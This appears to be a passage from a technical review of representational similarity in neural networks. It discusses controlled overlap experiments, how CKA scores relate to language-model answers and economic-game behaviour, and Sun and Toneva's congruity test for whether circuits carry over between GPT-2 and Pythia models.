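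To vary the data, they trained pairs of models on the same classes or kinds of text, but changed the proportion of examples that both models saw. Varying the task is harder, because giving two models more classes in common normally also gives them more images in common. The researchers therefore made a set of pictures that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. Every network saw the same pictures, and only the labels changed:

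| Labels for the two networks | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| shape; digit | 8; 10 |
| shape and digit; shape and colour | 80; 80 |
| shape, digit and colour; the same | 800; 800 |

In nearly all the image classifiers, image generators and small language models tested, more overlap of either kind went with more similar feature maps. Increasing both kinds together had the strongest effect.

This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of downloaded models, because the researchers controlled the training. But the labelling experiment changes two things at once. As the tasks overlap more, the number of classes also rises from about ten to 800, so the networks have to keep more information about each picture. Two networks with 800 classes might be similar because they share a task or because both have to keep most of the information in each picture. Training pairs of networks on equally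 detailed labels with different amounts of overlap would help to separate these explanations.

The results also suggest that large models may converge simply because developers train them on similar data for similar tasks. Such training should make the models more similar even if the data are misleading.

### Language models and their answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared similarity scores with the answers of 16 language models from eight families. They used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. For 14 of the models, they grouped the results by whether a pair of models gave the same answer:

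| Answers of the two models | Average linear CKA, middle layers |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.906 |
| Different | 0.951 |
| Both correct | 0.897 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.935 |

Similarity was higher where the models gave different answers. It was also higher on problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on those that at least ten solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest, without having tested it, that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways.

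Plain linear CKA is a poor choice here because it is biased when layers have far more neurons than there are problems, and there were only 201 hard problems. But this bias cannot easily explain the difference between hard and easy problems, since the two groups were of similar size and neighbour agreement also differed, at 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones. A more serious concern is that the groups contain different problems. If the hard group had a different mix of the four subjects, differences between subjects could raise its score, as differences between categories do with photographs. Within single subjects, the gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense.

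Untrained networks scored higher for similarity than trained ones, 0.864 against 0.612. With 800 inputs and 3,000 neurons, independent random features would score about 0.79, so the untrained networks' score alone is weak evidence that they are similar. But they also shared more neighbours than trained networks, 0.592 against 0.435. Some of the similarity between language models must therefore come from their common design and the inputs rather than from learning.

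Usama and Chang's other two findings are less secure. They report that CKA falls from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 they give elsewhere for deep layers. They also found that a probe for correctness trained on one model worked on another, and that removing the directions it used rarely changed an answer. But the probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so those directions may have held too little information about correctness for their removal to matter.

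Similarity can still predict some kinds of behaviour. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), language models played economic games with one another. In two of the games, contributing to a public good and dividing a dollar, representational similarity predicted the outcome even after controlling for how similar the models' choices were. In a third game, the similarity of their choices predicted the outcome, but representational similarity did not.

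These models differ in data, size, design and training objective all at once. A cleaner test would fine-tune one base model towards several objectives, compare the results layer by layer and measure their behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Neither study does this. Usama and Chang come closer by repeating their analysis on four base models without instruction tuning, where similarity was again higher on hard problems. Instruction tuning is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the pattern, but this result does not show how different objectives would change one model.

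### Carrying a finding from one model to another

Researchers sometimes identify the components of a small model that produce a certain behaviour (its circuit) and hope that a larger model produces it the same way. Two models can have similar features but compute their answers differently, so a high similarity score is not enough to justify that hope.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* develops a more specific test. Sun and Toneva start with two models, A and B, that perform the same task. They create a variant of A with the same mechanism by altering parts of A that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether A's features are closer to the variant's or to B's, and do the same starting from B. Their score, congruity, is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants. It is 1 if the variants are no closer than the other model,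 in which case the two models probably use the same method.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy barely distinguished the methods. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

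They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies by Merullo and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Consistent with this, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Representational similarity can therefore help identify a mechanism when researchers compare it with the variation that a single mechanism allows.

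The result supports using Pythia-160M to understand Pythia-2.8B, which is more than fifteen times as large, but only for this task, since the two models might work differently on others. The method also requires knowing which components are irrelevant in both models, so researchers still have to do part of the circuit analysis on the larger one. Pythia-160M also had unexpectedly high congruity with the medium GPT-2, and Pythia-410M with the small one, despite their different circuits. Before applying a finding from one model to another, a researcher should therefore disable the corresponding components in the second model and check whether its answers change in the same way.
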